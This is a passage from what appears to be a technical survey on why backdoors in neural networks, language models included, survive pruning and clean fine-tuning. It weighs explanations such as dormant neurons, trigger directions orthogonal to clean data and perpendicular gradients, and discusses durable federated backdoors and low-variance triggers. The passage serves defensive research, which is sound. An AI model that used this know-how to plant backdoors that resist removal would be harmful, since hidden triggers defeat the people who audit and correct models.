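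This is good evidence that the three backdoors depended on neurons that the normal task hardly needed. If those neurons were also out of reach of clean gradients, fine-tuning without pruning should have failed on all three networks. It clearly failed on only one. The table gives the ASR for these ordinary backdoors and for a second version of each, which shares its neurons with the clean task:

| Network | Backdoor | Before | After fine-tuning | After pruning and fine-tuning |
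|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | Shared neurons | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Ordinary | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Speech | Shared neurons | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | Shared neurons | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

The explanation predicts the traffic-sign result, but the face result is a serious problem for it. Liu and colleagues use the face network to illustrate dormant backdoor neurons, which stand out clearly when they compare the network's average activations on clean and triggered inputs. Yet fine-tuning eliminated this network's backdoor and left clean accuracy at 97.8%, and their explanation covers only cases where fine-tuning fails.

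One possible reason is that neurons in a deep network get their inputs from earlier layers, which training on clean data can change. Suppose the trigger's signal reached the neuron in the two-input network through an earlier weight that clean inputs also pass through, and fine-tuning halved that weight. The neuron's total on a triggered input would be 4 × 0.5 − 2 = 0, and the backdoor would stop working even though v, w and b had not changed.

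A neuron that is inactive at the start of fine-tuning may not stay inactive. *TARE* (2026), a re-test of backdoor defences, describes a mistake in its first version of fine-pruning. The code set the selected channels to zero once, then fine-tuned the network without keeping them at zero. Gradient descent made them nonzero again, so the result was an ordinary fine-tuned network. A zeroed channel followed by a plain ReLU would have received no gradient, so another part of the network, perhaps the offset in a normalization layer, probably kept the channels active.

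Liu and colleagues designed the shared-neuron backdoors to defeat pruning by forcing the clean task and the backdoor into the same set of neurons. In the face network, about 84% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer were then dormant on both clean and triggered images, and both kinds of image activated the same remaining neurons. Pruning alone no longer worked, because clean accuracy fell below 23% before the ASR dropped.

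Fine-tuning should work better on these backdoors, since clean data now activate the neurons they use. It worked much better on traffic signs, but slightly worse on speech, where it left an attack success rate of 52%, compared with 43.5% for the ordinary backdoor. It removed both versions completely on faces, so that result doesn't help compare them.

Even the traffic-sign comparison has another possible explanation. Fine-tuning raised the clean accuracy of the shared-neuron network from 82.0% to 87.2%, but that of the ordinary one only from 84.9% to 85.7%. The shared-neuron network apparently had more errors to correct, and its larger residuals could account for much of the difference. These experiments support the idea that ordinary backdoors often use neurons with low activity on clean data, but they are much weaker evidence that low activity is why backdoors survive fine-tuning.

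### Backdoors in neurons that clean data activate

Veldanda and Garg (2020) retested the sunglasses backdoor in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, varying the attacker's training settings, such as the learning rate, batch size, initial weights and optimizer. They found networks in which the backdoor neurons also fired on clean inputs. Pruning and fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate (ASR) of their sunglasses backdoor only from 99.98% to 95.97%.

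Pruning failed because the backdoor neurons were no longer among the least active. Fine-tuning failed too, though by Liu and colleagues' reasoning it should have succeeded, because clean data activated those neurons. In the other sunglasses network, the backdoor neurons were dormant, yet fine-tuning erased the backdoor. The dormancy explanation predicts the opposite result for each network. The fine-tuning settings may have differed, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it suggests that dormancy is neither sufficient nor necessary for a backdoor to survive. An active neuron does receive a gradient, but that gradient may be tiny, or it may not point in a direction that weakens the backdoor.

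Veldanda and Garg tested fine-pruning against nine backdoors. It brought the attack success rate below 20%, a generous threshold for success, for only one of them.

The results in *TARE* also vary a lot with how the attacker trained the network. Fine-tuning with BackdoorBench's settings left an average ASR of 1.5% on that benchmark's own backdoored networks, but 36.9% on those the *TARE* team had backdoored. For a second attack within BackdoorBench, neither fine-tuning nor fine-pruning removed the backdoor in any of eight runs. The team also found that a shared random seed had caused the defender in its image experiments to fine-tune on exactly the images that the attacker had mislabelled, now with correct labels. This overlap may have affected the comparison.

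In *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Jiang and Yi (2024) removed filters one at a time from 18-layer image networks with six different backdoors and recorded how much the clean loss and the backdoor loss rose each time. Removing some filters raised only the backdoor loss, removing others raised only the clean loss, removing "hybrid" filters raised both, and removing redundant filters raised neither.

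Hybrid filters are hard to reconcile with the idea that a backdoor consists entirely of spare neurons. Li, Jiang and Yi suggest that each hybrid filter contains separate clean and backdoor weights, but their experiment doesn't test this assumption. The results for pure backdoor filters also don't prove that those filters are dormant, because a filter can be active on every clean image and still be unimportant to the clean loss. In that case, clean training can change its weights.

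*Gradient Norm-based Fine-Tuning for Backdoor Defense in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) sorted the neurons of speech networks in the same way. Plain fine-tuning kept clean accuracy high but failed to reduce the attack success rate. Fine-tuning that also regularized the size of the gradient removed the backdoors and left fewer backdoor and hybrid neurons in the last two convolutional layers. If the hybrid neurons helped carry the backdoor, it had survived plain fine-tuning partly in neurons that were also active on clean data.

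Three papers from 2026 report backdoors that don't depend on dormant neurons:

- *DF-LoGiT* (2026) studies a vision transformer in which the backdoor neurons are active on clean images. After pruning and one epoch of clean fine-tuning, the ASR was still 92.51% on one measure and 100% on another, with clean accuracy slightly higher than before. The learning rate was only 0.00001, though, so even weights with substantial gradients would have moved very little.
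- *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) studies spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses. Its backdoor occupies neurons that clean samples also use, so removing the neurons that fire least on clean data does not disable it. The test left out the fine-tuning stage and therefore shows only where the backdoor is.
- *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) found that pruning low-activity neurons reduced the ASR clearly only when it removed so many that normal accuracy fell substantially too.

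These attacks are unusual, so they don't show how often ordinary poisoning produces dormant backdoor neurons. That question is unsettled, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), published eight years after the fine-pruning experiments, still describes it as a hypothesis that backdoors concentrate in inactive weights.

### Adding noise to activate the pathway

If fine-tuning fails because clean data don't activate the trigger pathway, then activating it artificially should make fine-tuning work. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, tried this by adding noise to the weights. For a neuron with weights w and bias b, and with h as the output of the previous layer, the noisy output is

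$$\sigma\big((1+\delta)\,w \cdot h + (1+\xi)\,b\big)$$

where σ is the activation function and δ and ξ are small numbers. Their method searches for the noise that raises the clean loss the most. In a backdoored network, this noise makes clean images from every class drift towards the attacker's target class. The network then trains to classify the same images correctly both with and without the noise, which gives clean labels a way to correct the pathway.

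The two-input network shows a limit of this method. On a clean input with x₂ = 0, the neuron's noisy total is (1 + ξ) × (−2), which stays negative for any noise below 100%. If clean inputs had x₂ = 0.4, the total would be 1.6 − 2 = −0.4, and 15% noise that increased the first term and shrank the second would change it to 1.84 − 1.7 = 0.14. So small noise can only activate neurons that clean inputs already bring close to their threshold, or neurons whose inputs change because of noise in earlier layers. If the method works on real networks, their backdoor neurons are probably less isolated from clean data than the one in this example.

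It does work. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 for 25 epochs, using clean data equal to 5% of the training set and a learning rate of 0.005. The ASRs were:

| Trigger | Before | Plain fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 99.41% | 87.81% | 1.97% |
| Faint blended image | 100% | 99.99% | 4.10% |
| Slight warping | 99.37% | 1.10% | 0.91% |
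| Different trigger for each image | 97.88% | 0.46% | 1.48% |
| Reduced colour precision | 99.93% | 4.46% | 2.58% |

Xu and colleagues say that standard fine-tuning doesn't effectively remove backdoors because clean data do not activate them. But in their table, standard fine-tuning removes three of the five backdoors with the same data and learning rate. Either clean data did activate those three, or something else removed them.

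They also looked for a mask that divides the features just before the final layer into clean and backdoor features. The backdoor features were prominent for the three triggers that plain fine-tuning removed, and much less distinct from clean features for the patch and the blended image. If separation from clean processing protected a backdoor, the backdoors with prominent features should have survived. This is only suggestive evidence against that explanation, because a mask over features doesn't measure dormancy directly.

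The noise makes the network misclassify clean images, so it also creates large residuals. Training on mislabelled images does the same, and in the *Selective Amnesia* experiments it weakened a backdoor without any attempt to activate its pathway. Some of the benefit of the noise could come from these residuals, so its success doesn't prove that activation was what clean training lacked.

### Weights that clean training rarely changes

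A weaker version of the explanation is easier to defend. In this version, a backdoor lasts longer when clean data produces smaller or less frequent updates to its weights, even if no neuron is dormant.

The best direct test comes from federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model on their own data and a central server combines their updates. An attacker who controls a few devices can plant a backdoor, but it usually fades once those devices stop taking part. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) explains that if the attacker has changed a weight that the clean task also uses, every later round of training is another chance for an honest device's update to change it back.

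"Neurotoxin: Durable Backdoors in Federated Learning" compared ordinary backdoors with ones that avoided the weights receiving the largest updates from honest participants. It measured how many training rounds passed before a backdoor's accuracy fell below 50%. In a model that predicted the next word in Reddit posts, an ordinary backdoor lasted 11 rounds, while one that avoided those weights lasted 67. Across ten language and image tasks, backdoors that avoided those weights lasted two to five times as long in most cases.

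The advantage was largest when the trigger was common in the clean data. With a three-word trigger phrase, the ordinary backdoor lasted 78 rounds and the other lasted 123. With a single common word as the trigger, the ordinary backdoor lasted 32 rounds and the other 122. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to updates from honest devices, which almost always overwrite the numbers that represent a common word.

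This is fairly strong evidence that smaller clean updates help a backdoor last. The backdoors still faded, however, which a true zero gradient would have prevented. In the cases that Zhang and colleagues checked, avoiding heavily updated weights also made the backdoor loss curve less sharply around the trained weights. Each change to the weights may therefore have damaged the backdoor less, which could partly explain its longer lifespan.

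Another test supports the idea that backdoors last longer in weights that honest updates barely change. When the server added a little random noise to the weights during training, the ordinary backdoor's lifespan fell by about a quarter, from 17 rounds to 13. The lifespan of the backdoor in rarely updated weights fell by about two-fifths, from 70 rounds to 41. The noise affected all weights equally, including those that honest updates had mostly left alone, so it removed part of the second backdoor's protection. In 2018, Liu and colleagues had proposed a similar method, adding noise to a suspicious network's weights before fine-tuning. They pointed out that enough noise must erase any backdoor, since in the limit it amounts to retraining from scratch.

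## Trigger features that lie outside the clean data

A backdoor can survive clean training even when its neurons are active on every clean input. Suppose two neurons always give the same output h on clean data, and their outgoing weights are 3 and −3, so their effects cancel. A trigger that raises the first output by 1 and lowers the second by 1 adds 3 + 3 = 6 to the score. On clean data both weights have the same gradient, the residual times h, so a training step changes them by the same amount. If they become 3.1 and −2.9, the trigger still adds 3.1 + 2.9 = 6. Pruning the least active neurons would miss this backdoor because neither neuron is dormant.

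A backdoor survives training on clean data when its trigger shifts the input or the network's internal features in a direction orthogonal to the clean data. In input space, the trigger adds a vector v to the input, and v is orthogonal to the clean data if its inner product with every clean input x is zero (v · x = 0). In feature space, φ(x) is the vector of outputs from an internal layer, and the trigger shifts it by φ(x′) − φ(x), where x′ is the input with the trigger added. This shift may or may not be orthogonal to the clean features.

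Both properties differ from orthogonality between the clean and backdoor gradients, which are vectors with one entry per weight. In a linear model with output w · x, the gradient on a clean input x is a residual times x, and the gradient on its triggered version is another residual times x + v. If the trigger v is orthogonal to x, the inner product of x and x + v is still the squared length of x. The two gradients can therefore be far from orthogonal even when the trigger is orthogonal to the data.

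### Why a linear model keeps its response to the trigger

In a linear model, every clean example x_i contributes a gradient of r_i x_i, where r_i is its residual. Each step therefore subtracts some multiple of each clean input from the weights. After any number of steps,

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \sum_i c_i\, x_i$$

where c_i is the learning rate times the residual on x_i, added up over all the steps. Taking the inner product with a trigger direction v that is orthogonal to every clean input gives

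$$w_{\text{new}} \cdot v = w_{\text{old}} \cdot v - \sum_i c_i\,(x_i \cdot v) = w_{\text{old}} \cdot v$$

The span of the clean inputs is the set of all their weighted sums. Gradient descent changes the weights only along directions in this span, so the response to a direction orthogonal to it never changes. This is true for any learning rate, any order of examples and any loss that depends only on the model's output. If the trigger lies partly inside the span, only the response to its orthogonal part is guaranteed not to change. Weight decay removes this guarantee, and Adam can too, because it rescales each entry of the gradient separately.

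Suppose a linear classifier has three inputs and weights (2, −1, 6). The third input is always zero in clean data, and the trigger sets it to 1. The clean input (−1, 1, 0) belongs to the negative class and scores −3. Adding the trigger raises the score to +3, so the attack works. If the target is −4 and the loss is half the squared error, one training step on the clean input with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the weights to (2.1, −1.1, 6). The clean score falls to −3.2 and the triggered score to 2.8, because both inputs share the first two features. The third weight doesn't change because its input is zero, so the trigger still adds 6. Defeating the attack on this input would require a clean score below −6, but training moves the score toward −4.

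### When clean inputs overlap slightly with the trigger

Real data are rarely exactly orthogonal to a trigger. Suppose the third input is +a or −a at random in clean data, regardless of the label and the other inputs. Averaged over the data, the gradient for the trigger weight is a² times the weight, so each step multiplies the weight by 1 − ηa². The a is squared because the trigger weight causes errors proportional to a on clean inputs, and the gradient multiplies those errors by a again.

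The attack on the example above fails once the trigger weight has dropped from 6 to about 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, this takes:

| Size of the overlap, a | Shrinkage per step | Steps until the weight halves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 7 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 693 |
| 0.01 | 0.001% | about 69,000 |
| 0 | none | never |

Reducing the trigger's overlap with the clean data tenfold makes the backdoor last 100 times as long. In a short fine-tuning run, a backdoor whose trigger has a small overlap is almost as likely to survive as one whose trigger is orthogonal to the clean data.

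In real images, the third input may not be zero in clean examples. If it is 0.5 in every clean example, the clean data isn't orthogonal to the trigger, but the input's weight acts like a bias. The weight's gradient is half the sum of the residuals, so the weight stops changing once the residuals sum to zero. A constant input therefore protects the trigger weight almost as well as an input of zero. If the third input instead tends to be high in clean examples of the target class, the weight helps classify those examples, so clean training will not drive it to zero.

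### Which parts of a network this covers

The span argument applies exactly to the first layer of a network if every neuron there connects to every pixel. The gradient for such a neuron's incoming weights is a multiple of the input, so training on clean data doesn't change the layer's response to a trigger orthogonal to that data. Later layers can still change how they use that response.

Convolutional networks don't get this protection. Because a filter uses the same weights at every position, its gradient combines small windows from the whole image. A 3×3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights, and windows from ordinary photos almost certainly vary in all 27 directions. Even if one corner is black in every clean photo, windows elsewhere still train the same filter. If orthogonality protects backdoors in these networks, it probably does so in the features of later layers.

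In *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Li and Liu (2024) study a two-layer network with a fixed second layer. Each image is divided into sections, one containing a class feature and the rest containing noise, and the attacker replaces one noise section with the trigger. Clean examples update the filters only along the class features and the noise, while poisoned examples add a term along the trigger. Li and Liu use the formula for these updates to analyse how a backdoor is planted, but it also implies that in an idealized case with no noise and a trigger orthogonal to the class features, clean training would leave every filter's response to the trigger unchanged. With noise, clean updates would have small random components along the trigger.

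The span argument also applies when fine-tuning changes only the last layer, with φ(x) in place of x. In the last-layer experiment by Karim and colleagues, ordinary gradient descent left the backdoors almost intact, as expected if the trigger features were orthogonal to the clean features. But natural gradient descent nearly eliminated the backdoors, even though an exact natural-gradient step also stays within the span of the clean features. So those triggers were probably not outside the span. It seems that they overlapped slightly with the clean features and that ordinary gradient descent was too slow to remove the backdoors through this overlap.

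### Why high dimension makes small overlaps common

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular. The inner product of two random unit vectors in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d. This is 0.58 in three dimensions, but only 0.018, or an angle of about 89°, in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image.

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound on the probability that a random direction is nearly orthogonal to every training example. For 50,000 examples in 3,072 dimensions, there is at least a 99.8% chance that the direction's inner product with every example is below 0.1 when all vectors are scaled to unit length. An attacker therefore doesn't need to see the data to find such a direction.

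A wide angle between the trigger and the clean images does not guarantee that the backdoor survives. 50,000 images can span all 3,072 dimensions, in which case no direction is orthogonal to all of them. The length of the images also matters. If each pixel has a typical size of 1, an image has a length of about 55, and its component along a random direction has a typical size of 1, which corresponds to the top row of the table above. The backdoor decays slowly when the data vary much less along the trigger than along the directions in which they vary most, because those directions limit how large the learning rate can be before training diverges.

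A small fine-tuning set more reliably helps the backdoor survive. A thousand images span at most 1,000 of the 3,072 input dimensions. On average, at least two-thirds of a random trigger's squared length lies outside that span, and fine-tuning a linear classifier on those images would not change its response to that part, however long it trained. This holds even if the full dataset varies in every direction.

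### What theory establishes about planting

Most of the theory on this subject concerns how attackers can plant a backdoor. The theorems below don't cover further clean training of a backdoored model, so any conclusion drawn from them about survival is an inference.

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, use "memorization capacity" to measure how much room a type of model has for rules that don't affect its predictions on clean data. This capacity is the largest number of separate sets of inputs to which the model could assign any combination of labels while still agreeing with the true classifier on clean data with probability one. They prove that in their setting, a backdoor attack can succeed if and only if this capacity is at least one for the sets of inputs that the available triggers can produce.

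For linear classifiers in d dimensions, the capacity is at least d − s when the clean data occupy only s of those dimensions. In the three-dimensional example, it is at least 3 − 2 = 1, which is enough for the backdoor in the third input. The poisoned examples can be a tiny share of the training data, provided there are enough of them. A random trigger also works when there are many more dimensions than the clean data occupy.

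When clean data fill a solid region, certain linear classifiers have a capacity of zero and no such backdoor is possible. More flexible models can have a capacity above zero even then. In one of Manoj and Blum's examples, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model's label can switch more often along this line than the true label does. The capacity is at least half the number of spare switches, rounded down. Two spare switches are enough to give a single point the wrong label, and clean data include any given point with probability zero. So the spare flexibility that a backdoor needs can come from sources other than an unused dimension.

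If a backdoored classifier and a clean one both make no errors on clean data, clean accuracy gives no reason to prefer either. Gradient descent could still drift from the backdoored classifier to the clean one, and the theorem does not establish whether it does.

In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) study which triggers work best by bounding the poisoned model's error on clean and triggered inputs. Part of each bound depends on how many clean inputs lie more than a quarter of the trigger's length from their class average, measured along the trigger direction. If clean data follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in that direction, 0.27% of them lie beyond this distance for a trigger of length 12. If the standard deviation is 0.1, a trigger of length 1.2 is enough to give the same percentage.

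For bell-shaped data, the best trigger of a given length points in the direction of lowest variance. If clean data don't vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any length in that direction succeeds once there is enough training data, which helps explain why invisible triggers can work. In a simulation with two inputs and 100 training examples, Wang and colleagues found that the backdoor worked best when the trigger pointed in the direction of lowest variance, which was perpendicular to the line between the two class averages.

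Peinemann and colleagues show that a single poisoned example can be enough to implant a backdoor. In a linear classifier, the example leaves an imprint on the weights that grows with the square of its length. The interference from each clean example grows only in proportion to that length, and it stays small because the poisoned example is nearly orthogonal to the clean ones. If the poisoned example is long enough, its imprint outweighs the interference. The proof can require an enormous length, but Peinemann and colleagues report complete success on real datasets with much shorter examples.

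They also prove that if clean data have zero mean and variance along the poisoned direction, the poisoned linear model gives the same outputs on clean data as a clean model. This comes closest to a result about survival. Identical outputs mean identical residuals, and by the span argument those residuals cannot change the response to the trigger. However, their training objective penalizes large weights, so if training continued with that penalty but without the poisoned example, the imprint would gradually shrink to zero.

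A stronger trigger isn't always a better one. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, hold the trigger fixed at test time and vary its strength q during training. For linear models with squared-error loss, many dimensions and a trigger almost orthogonal to the difference between the classes, the learned response to the trigger is approximately

$$\frac{A\,q}{B + C q^2}$$

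where A, B and C are positive numbers that depend on the data and the training settings. The response peaks at q = √(B/C) and then declines. To see why, suppose the trigger has to add 3 to the score of each poisoned example. At a training strength of 1 this takes a weight of 3, but at a strength of 10 a weight of 0.3 is enough. A test trigger of strength 1 then adds only 0.3. At very low strengths the necessary weight would be huge, and the penalty on large weights prevents the model from learning it.

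Flynn and colleagues found the same peak in an 18-layer network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, with a 2×2-pixel trigger in 5% of the data. Accuracy on clean data rose with the strength of the trigger used in training, because strongly triggered examples are easy to fit and interfere less with the normal task. The peak doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' finding that larger triggers work better, because Wang and colleagues used the same trigger in training and testing.

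Both papers identify low-variance directions as the most effective for planting a trigger. In the table above, the trigger weight also decays most slowly in these directions. If the same holds in deep networks, the triggers that are easiest to plant should also be the hardest to remove by clean training. Neither paper tests this prediction.

### Triggers that resemble clean data

The digit experiments in *BadNets* fit the orthogonality explanation well because the trigger sits in a corner that is dark in every clean image. But in photographs, the pixels under a patch vary widely. A patch also overwrites those pixels, so it shifts each image differently, while Wang and colleagues assume in their theory that the trigger always adds the same vector.

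Even when every pixel varies across the clean data, some directions in pixel space can have little variance, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Suppose two neighbours each have a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.95. The variance is 1.95 along the direction that brightens both equally, but only 0.05 along the direction that brightens one and darkens the other by the same amount. A checkerboard pattern is therefore much closer to lying outside the clean data than a solid white square, though the square's sharp edges may also be unusual.

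The variance of the trigger direction doesn't determine on its own whether a backdoor survives. Wang and colleagues compared four attacks on CIFAR-10 and found that the *BadNets* patch shifted low-variance dimensions less than the other three triggers, which included slight warping. If low variance decided which backdoors survive, the patch should be the easiest to remove. It was the easiest in the experiment by Wei and colleagues, but in the one by Xu and colleagues, plain fine-tuning removed the warping trigger and left the patch working.

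A defender of the explanation can apply it to features instead of pixels. Suppose a patch turns nine pixels white, with white coded as 1 and black as 0. A neuron that adds up the nine values, subtracts 8.5 and applies a ReLU outputs 0.5 on the patch and zero on nearly all clean images, even though each pixel varies across those images. So a trigger made of ordinary pixel values can still produce an unusual feature.

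This reply is plausible, but it makes the explanation harder to test. Any working backdoor must produce some internal difference between clean and triggered inputs, so a researcher can always find an unusual feature afterwards. To be useful, the explanation has to predict which backdoors will survive, using the overlap measured before fine-tuning.

Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning on clean data doesn't depend only on how far its trigger lies outside that data. Fine-tuning erased the sunglasses backdoor that Liu and colleagues tested, but not the one that Veldanda and Garg trained with different settings. Sunglasses are equally far outside the clean data in both cases, so the different outcomes must come from either the fine-tuning settings or what the two networks learned.

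Triggers that combine ordinary objects are even harder to explain with the input-space version of this argument. If the clean data include each object separately, a linear model trains directly on both, so only a nonlinear feature for the combination could lie outside the clean data.

The clearest supporting example comes from language models, which store a separate list of numbers for each word in their vocabulary. If the trigger is a rare word that never appears in the fine-tuning data, its list gets a gradient of exactly zero. Training regularly updates a common word's list, which is consistent with how quickly common-word backdoors faded in the *Neurotoxin* experiments. But clean training also changes the later layers that process these lists, so a rare-word backdoor can fade too.

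### Whether the backdoor direction outlasts the trigger

If a backdoor is a response to a direction in feature space, a defence could block the original trigger without removing that response. Another pattern that shifts the features in the same direction would still activate the backdoor. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) call such patterns alternative triggers and search for them.

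They first estimate the backdoor direction in the 512 features just before the final layer. They average these features over clean images, average them again over the same images with the trigger, and subtract:

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}} \rVert}$$

To check the estimate, the researchers took the features of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images and moved them along d without changing the images. The average probability of the attacker's class rose from about 7% to about 90% when the features had moved 60% as far as the real trigger moves them, and was close to 100% at the full distance. So for the patch backdoor in this test, moving the features along one direction was enough to reproduce the trigger's effect.

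They then searched for small changes to each image that would both raise the score of the attacker's class and move the features along d. They ran this search on 18-layer CIFAR-10 networks that had been repaired either by Xu and colleagues' noise-based fine-tuning or by training them to match the internal attention maps of a clean network.

| Original trigger | ASR after noise-based repair | Alternative triggers | ASR after attention-based repair | Alternative triggers |
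|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 11.73% | 80.88% | 8.92% | 63.38% |
| Slight warping | 8.58% | 81.96% | 10.37% | 68.06% |
| Faint blended image | 9.44% | 87.48% | 7.86% | 79.11% |
| Different trigger for each image | 21.13% | 74.22% | 10.43% | 85.02% |

Abad and colleagues conclude that the repairs removed the trigger and left the backdoor. Their figures don't establish this, because almost any image classifier is vulnerable to small, carefully chosen changes. Before any repair, a standard search without guidance from d pushed 97–99% of images into the attacker's class for three of the four backdoors, changing each pixel by at most about 3% of its range. The missing comparison is the same guided search on networks that never had a backdoor. If it also succeeded there 80% of the time, the repaired networks would have no special weakness. Abad and colleagues did test the original triggers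 on clean networks and found almost no effect, but that test doesn't show whether the guided search would succeed on them.

The direction d may also be less specific to the backdoor than it appears. In their measurements, moving along d mainly raises the score of the attacker's class, as the features of genuine images of that class should also do. A search that pushes features along d could therefore be giving a cat image the features of an ordinary dog, without involving the backdoor. The retraining comparison by Zhu, Wei and colleagues is stronger on this point because it included networks that never had a backdoor.

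Abad and colleagues also claim to prove that alternative triggers must exist, but their argument is informal. They reason that a network compresses many images into similar features, so several patterns should be able to cause the same shift. They add that clean features vary little along the direction d once the images of the attacker's class are left out, which is the feature-space equivalent of lying outside the clean data.

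That exception matters for fine-tuning because a defender's clean data normally include the attacker's class. Suppose an image of that class has a component of 2 along d, and the network gives the correct label a probability of 90%. A last-layer step with a learning rate of 0.1 then increases the class score's response to d by 0.1 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.02. If genuine images of the attacker's class lie along d, clean training actively maintains part of the backdoor, and the trigger works because its features overlap with clean data. Abad and colleagues didn't test plain clean fine-tuning, so their experiments can't show which of these effects is larger.

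## When the clean and backdoor gradients are perpendicular

Perpendicular clean and backdoor gradients could protect a backdoor even if it has no dormant neurons and its trigger lies within the clean data. Zhang and colleagues make the fullest case for this explanation in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, which compares 14 attacks and 12 defences. However, they assume most of what their theory is meant to prove, and the angles they measured are well below 90°.

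### A backdoor learned before the clean task

Networks learn a backdoor much faster than they learn their normal task. Zhang and colleagues trained 18-layer networks on poisoned CIFAR-10 data, and after 10 epochs the one with a patch trigger had an ASR of 100% but a clean accuracy of only 71%. Clean accuracy took until epoch 100 to reach 94%. They therefore treat poisoned training as two tasks in sequence, the backdoor and then the clean task. This raises the question of why the network doesn't forget the backdoor while it learns the clean task.

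In ordinary poisoned training, the poisoned examples stay in the data and keep repairing any damage to the backdoor. Another experiment tested whether the backdoor survives without this repair, by training for 10 epochs on poisoned data and then 100 epochs on clean data alone. Clean accuracy rose from 73% to 91%, and the attack success rate was still 100% at the end.

This is a serious problem for the small-residual explanation. A network with 73% accuracy gets more than a quarter of images wrong, so the clean examples had large residuals at the start of the second stage and must have changed the weights a lot. Something other than small residuals must have protected the backdoor in this network. The test covers only one patch attack, though, the type that faded in the experiment by Wei and colleagues, and an ASR of 100% can hide a shrinking gap between the scores.

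### What the theorem assumes

Orthogonal gradient descent is a method for learning several tasks in sequence without forgetting. It removes from each new step any part that lies along the gradients of the old tasks. Zhang and colleagues borrow this framework for their first theorem. Write θ_b for the weights after the backdoor stage and θ_c for the weights after the clean stage. They assume that for every triggered training input x_b,

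$$\nabla f(x_b;\theta_b)\cdot(\theta_c-\theta_b)=0$$

and conclude that clean training leaves the output on triggered inputs unchanged:

$$f(x_b;\theta_c)=f(x_b;\theta_b)$$

The proof assumes a network so large that its output is approximately a linear function of its weights near θ_b. The change in the output is then the gradient times the movement of the weights, which is zero because the two are assumed to be perpendicular.

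Suppose a network has two weights and its output gradient on a triggered input is (0, 3). If clean training moves the weights by (0.8, 0), the triggered output doesn't change. If it moves them by (0.8, −0.1), the output falls by 0.3. The theorem covers the first case, but the dispute is about which case describes real training. The theorem adds very little because, in a linearized network, moving the weights at right angles to the gradient is equivalent to leaving the output unchanged.

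A defender can't preserve the backdoor by accident with orthogonal gradient descent, because the method needs the backdoor's gradients, and computing those requires the trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't force its steps to be perpendicular to the backdoor gradient, so whether they are has to be measured.

### A bound for ordinary gradient descent

Their second theorem drops the assumption of exact orthogonality. Let δ(x_b) be the change in the output on a triggered input over the whole clean stage. For a squared-error loss, the inequality (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b² gives

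$$L_b^{\text{after}} \le 2L_b^{\text{before}} + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(x_b)^2\big]$$

The backdoor loss before clean training is small because the network has already learned the backdoor. Survival therefore depends on δ, which they bound using the tangent kernel:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(x_b)^2\big] \le \frac{1}{n_b}\,\big\lVert K_{cc}^{-1}\big\rVert^2\,\lVert\tilde r\rVert^2 \sum_{i,j}K(x_{c,i},x_{b,j})^2$$

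n_b is the number of triggered inputs, K_cc is the matrix of kernel values between clean examples, and r̃ is again the list of differences between the clean labels and the initial outputs. The norm of K_cc's inverse is one divided by the smallest eigenvalue of K_cc. The sum covers every pair of one clean and one triggered input.

Suppose there is one clean input and one triggered input. The clean input has a kernel value of 4 with itself and 0.4 with the triggered input, and the gap is 0.5. Clean training then changes the triggered output by 0.4/4 × 0.5 = 0.05, which is 0.0025 when squared. If the backdoor loss was 0.001 before clean training, it is at most 2 × 0.001 + 2 × 0.0025 = 0.007 afterwards.

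Either small gaps or small kernel values can make the bound small, so it covers both the small-residual explanation and the overlap explanation. Zhang and colleagues treat the gaps as constant and attribute the backdoor's survival entirely to the lack of overlap. They also infer that a large overlap means clean training will remove the backdoor, which doesn't follow. A small upper bound guarantees survival, but the backdoor can also survive when the bound is large, because the contributions of different clean examples can cancel or even favour the attacker's class.

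The bound may also be too loose to be useful for a real network. If two clean images have almost the same gradient, the smallest eigenvalue of K_cc is close to zero, and a dataset of 50,000 photos probably contains many near-duplicates. An eigenvalue of 0.01 multiplies the bound by 10,000.

The derivation also mistakenly treats the matrix of clean gradients as invertible, which requires as many clean examples as weights. The 18-layer network has about 11 million weights, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. If the matrix were invertible, the clean gradients would span the entire weight space, and no triggered input with a nonzero gradient could be perpendicular to all of them. The assumption therefore rules out the case the theory is about. However, the bound also follows from the kernel formula in *Selective Amnesia*, which only needs the much smaller matrix K_cc to be invertible.

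### The measured angles

Zhang and colleagues averaged the loss gradient over a batch of 1,024 clean samples and a batch of 1,024 triggered samples, then calculated the angle between the two averages. At epoch 100, the angle was 78.8° for the patch from *BadNets*, 72.6° for a blended image and 61.0° for a trigger that imitates a reflection. It was 43.0° for a composite trigger, which combines features found in clean data, and 42.3° for a clean network.

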